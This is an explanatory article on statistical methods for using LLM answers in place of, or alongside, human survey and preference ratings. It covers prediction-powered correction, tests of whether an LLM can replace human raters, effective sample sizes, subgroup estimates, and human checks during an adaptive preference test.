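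The corrected result has a margin of error of about 5 points. The LLM's answers alone would give 62% with a margin of only 1 point, but that estimate is probably wrong.

The method makes no assumption about how the LLM works, but in its basic form both samples have to be random draws from the same set of pairs. The LLM must also be independent of the human sample, so a tester who rewrites the prompt until the LLM matches the 200 human answers needs new human answers to measure the remaining error. If some of the panel's answers come from chatbots, the correction will make the LLM look more accurate than it is.

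### How accurate the LLM has to be

The LLM in the example agrees with people on 86% of pairs. If they agreed on only about 75%, the variance of the difference between the human and LLM answers would be close to 0.25, the same as the variance of the human answers, and the LLM would add almost no precision. If they agreed even less often, the corrected figure would be less precise than the panel's figure alone.

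A later version of the method avoids this problem. As *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) explains, it includes a tuning parameter that gives the predictions less influence when they are poor. For an average, this amounts to

corrected average = human average + λ × (LLM's average on the large set − LLM's average on the small set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human answers. In the example, the best λ is about 0.73, which gives a corrected figure of 53.5% and makes the estimate from 200 human answers about as precise as one from 415 human answers without the LLM.

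The table shows what 200 human answers are worth at different levels of agreement between people and the LLM. It assumes that each chooses plan A half the time, and that the LLM has rated far more pairs than people have.

| Pairs on which the LLM and people agree | Original method | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 556 |
| 86% | 357 | 415 |
| 75% | 200 | 267 |
| 67% | 152 | 226 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |

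In the life-story experiment, GPT-5.4 matched about 67% of people's choices. At that rate of agreement, the original method would waste almost a quarter of the human answers, while the tuned method would add the equivalent of 26 human answers.

People answer inconsistently, which limits how much any LLM can add to a human sample. At the 13% error rate in Clayton and colleagues' conjoint surveys, even an LLM that predicted everyone's real preferences perfectly could make 200 human answers only as informative as about 440. The result would still contain the errors people make when answering.

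### Tests for replacing human raters

A correction uses the LLM whether or not it is a good substitute for a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer to that question. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, check whether the LLM or that person agrees better with the others.
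2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
3. Test statistically whether the LLM's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
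4. Repeat this for each person and correct for having run several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The team tested six models on ten sets of human ratings. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations. It is also the set most similar to a SEED-SET comparison. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of items, while two experts agreed with each other on 66%, so its failure doesn't prove that it was worse than the experts. Each expert had rated only about 80 items, which may have been too few to show that GPT-4o was good enough.

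This test needs the same people to rate a shared set of items, which is difficult with busy raters such as utility commissioners. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human answers for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. It repeats this many times with different random draws of items and answers. The LLM passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if human agreement is 0.4 on Krippendorff's alpha, it may fall as low as 0.34.

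Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging how persuasive a text is. About 100 items, with at least 300 human answers in total, were often enough.

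The test is least informative when people barely agree, because it then allows a larger loss of agreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement (alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets in which people chose between AI-generated images, videos or recordings had an alpha below 0.2. The life-story experiment would only just qualify, because two people chose the same life 61% of the time, an alpha of about 0.22.

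### How many people an LLM is worth

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) takes another approach, expressing an LLM's accuracy as a number of survey respondents. It starts from the fact that repeating a question doesn't remove an LLM's persistent errors. If 40% of people would say yes but 60% of the LLM's answers are yes, the confidence interval from a few simulated answers is wide enough to include the true 40%, while the interval from thousands is narrow and excludes it.

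They therefore take questions with known human results and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the margin of error still includes the human result on nearly all the questions. That number, adjusted because the margin is deliberately widened, is the LLM's effective sample size. GPT-4o's effective sample size was about 58 people on questions from Pew's opinion surveys. When predicting how middle-school students would answer maths questions, all eight models in the study had effective sample sizes of around 20 or fewer.

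Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use a simpler definition. An LLM is worth r people if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a random sample of r people:

r = variance of one person's answer ÷ the LLM's average squared error

Suppose 60% of people prefer plan 1 and the LLM is typically off by 10 percentage points. The variance of one answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, so r is 0.24 / 0.01 = 24.

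That is close to what the best models achieved. Sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 people on 961 questions from older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended. The newer polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better. For three survey programmes with many respondents in Africa, Latin America and other regions less represented online, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 people.

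If a tester combines a survey of n people with the LLM's prediction, weighted as r people, the result is on average as accurate as a survey of n + r people. A survey of 200 people would then be about as accurate as one of 223. The weight doesn't have to be exact, because any weight up to 2r improves on the human sample alone. But these gains are averages over many questions, and the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

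Using more models hardly helps because they tend to make the same mistakes. All 16 together were about as informative as 25 people, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two LLMs adds little reason to trust their answer.

These figures are much lower than the 160 people the LLM was worth in the first example because the two methods use different information. In the example, the LLM's answers vary from pair to pair and help predict how people's answers vary. Bang's team instead measured how well an LLM predicts the overall result of one question. If 200 residents all judge the same two plans and the LLM always picks plan 1, its answer can't predict which residents will disagree, so prediction-powered inference returns the residents' average.

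Showing the LLM real answers improves accuracy more than adding other models does. On weekly American polls, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people without any human data. Adding 12 other models increased that by 1.5. Putting the results of three other questions from the same survey in the prompt raised it to 38.5, and putting in the results of half the survey raised it to 50.5. A grid tester could put 50 of the 200 human answers in the prompt and use the other 150 to measure the remaining error. Using the same answers for both would make the LLM look more accurate than it is.

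### Groups too small to check

A sample large enough for the whole panel may be too small to give a precise estimate for the group a tester cares about most. If only 20 of the 200 human answers come from rural customers, the corrected figure for that group has a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

Applying the panel's overall correction to every group can make the error worse for some of them. Suppose the LLM predicts that 50% of rural customers prefer plan A, and the true figure is 60%. Subtracting the panel's 8-point correction gives 42%.

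One solution is to collect more human answers where the LLM is least accurate. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with a random sample of people and uses their answers to predict which demographic groups' answers the LLM gets most wrong. It then collects more of the remaining human answers from those groups and updates the predictions after each batch.

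Bang and colleagues found that measuring the whole population well also helps with groups. Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 27 members of a group, on average across 20 demographic and political groups. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, it was worth 163. Much of the gain came from a calculation that a tester can do by hand:

estimate for the group = real overall result + (LLM's prediction for the group − LLM's prediction for everyone)

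If the LLM predicts 70% for rural customers and 62% for everyone, and the real overall figure is 54%, the corrected estimate for rural customers is 70% minus the 8-point overall error, or 62%. This works when the LLM makes a similar error for the group and for the population, but fails when the LLM is wrong about how the group differs, as it was when it predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents. The group results also come from political polls by one American pollster, so they may not apply to choices between grid plans.

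### Raters who disagree for good reasons

An accurate average can still hide a conflict between groups, so a tester looking for such conflicts has to correct each group's results separately. The replacement tests are even less suited to finding them. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between fixed options, the ideal rater under their test always gives the majority's answer, so it would never express a minority's view. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, most of the models that passed also increased agreement among the raters, which is useful for labelling restaurant reviews but a warning sign in a preference test.

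Omar and colleagues offer two variants for such cases. One fails an LLM if it increases agreement too much, and the other runs the test separately for each group. They applied the second to safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four models passed with all raters together, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### A model that changes after calibration

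A correction applies only to the model and prompt it was estimated for. Suppose the provider replaces the model in the first example with a more accurate one, which prefers plan A in 56% of the 10,000 pairs when the right figure is 54%. Subtracting the old correction of 8 points would give 48%, increasing the error from 2 points to 6.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) suggests that pairwise results are likely to change less than absolute scores when the model changes. That may protect SEED-SET somewhat, but small changes could still matter because the correction is often only a few points.

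The human answers remain useful after a model update. The tester can have the new model rate the same 200 pairs, measure its error, and then rerun the 10,000 pairs with it. This costs little and needs no new survey unless people's views have changed or the new model was trained on the human answers. Testers should use a fixed version of a model where the provider offers one, and should never apply one correction to combined answers from two versions.

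### Human checks during an adaptive test

SEED-SET poses a harder problem because the LLM's earlier answers determine which pairs come next. If the LLM gives resilience too little weight, the search will soon propose few resilient plans, and correcting the ratings at the end won't recover the plans it skipped. People who check only the proposed pairs may also agree with the LLM nearly every time, because the search has avoided the plans they would have disagreed about.

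*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a related case. For example, a website might ask people to compare answers from two chatbots and use earlier votes to decide which chatbots to show next. An LLM judge predicts the votes, and the method uses the real votes to correct the judge's errors.

The method corrects for the adaptive choice of pairs by dividing each human answer by the probability that the site would show that pair. An answer counts 20 times if its pair had a 5% chance of being shown, and twice if the chance was 50%. Every pair must keep some minimum chance of selection, or these weights become very large. The method also gives the LLM judge less influence on pairs where it predicts poorly. In simulations, the method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision, because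 the site could show expensive chatbots less often.

Sargent and colleagues also prove a limit on replacing people with an LLM. Unless the LLM predicts every human answer perfectly, no well-behaved method can estimate people's preference on a pair with the usual precision if the chance of showing them that pair shrinks to zero. An adaptive test therefore has to keep asking people until it ends.

SEED-SET doesn't meet these conditions. In each round it proposes the pair with the highest score, so no other pair can be selected, and weighting can't correct for that afterwards. Each plan also consists of 40 numbers, so the possible pairs are practically endless, whereas a website compares a fixed list of chatbots. A tester could draw a fixed list of perhaps 1,000 plans before the run and have the search choose from it.

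The tester would then need two kinds of human check. First, each proposed pair should have a fixed chance, such as one in four, of also going to a person, who shouldn't see the LLM's answer. These checks measure the LLM's error on the plans the search is examining. Second, the tester should regularly give both a person and the LLM a random pair from the whole list. If the human and LLM answers differ on 10% of the proposed pairs but 30% of the random ones, the search may be missing plans that people would like.

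Checking a quarter of the 40 comparisons in one run gives ten checks, which is too few to estimate the disagreement rate reliably. If the true rate is 14%, ten checks could easily show anything from zero to three disagreements. The tester would need about 20 runs with the same model and prompt to collect 200 checks.

Checking uncertain cases more often makes better use of people's time, provided the tester weights the results to correct for it. Suppose the LLM's confidence is low on 200 of 400 comparisons, and the tester sends half of those to people but only a tenth of the rest. People disagree with the LLM on 30 of the 100 low-confidence comparisons they check and on one of the 20 others. The raw disagreement rate is 31 out of 120, or 26%. Counting each low-confidence comparison twice and each of the others ten times gives (60 + 10) ÷ 400, or 17.5%, which is the better estimate for the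 whole set.

The tester also needs a rule for when to stop. Ordinary margins of error assume a sample size fixed in advance, so a tester who stops when the results look good will be wrong more often than the margin implies. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) and *CELEUS* (2026) discuss confidence sequences, which are margins that stay valid whenever the tester stops. These margins are usually wider than ordinary ones.

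Like Clayton and colleagues' correction, these estimates don't show which individual answers are wrong. The tester can replace the LLM's answer with the person's on every checked pair, but if only one pair in four is checked, most of the errors would remain. It would be sensible to set a maximum disagreement rate before the run. If the checks show a higher rate, the tester should stop, revise the prompt, and start again with new human checks, because the old ones influenced the revision.
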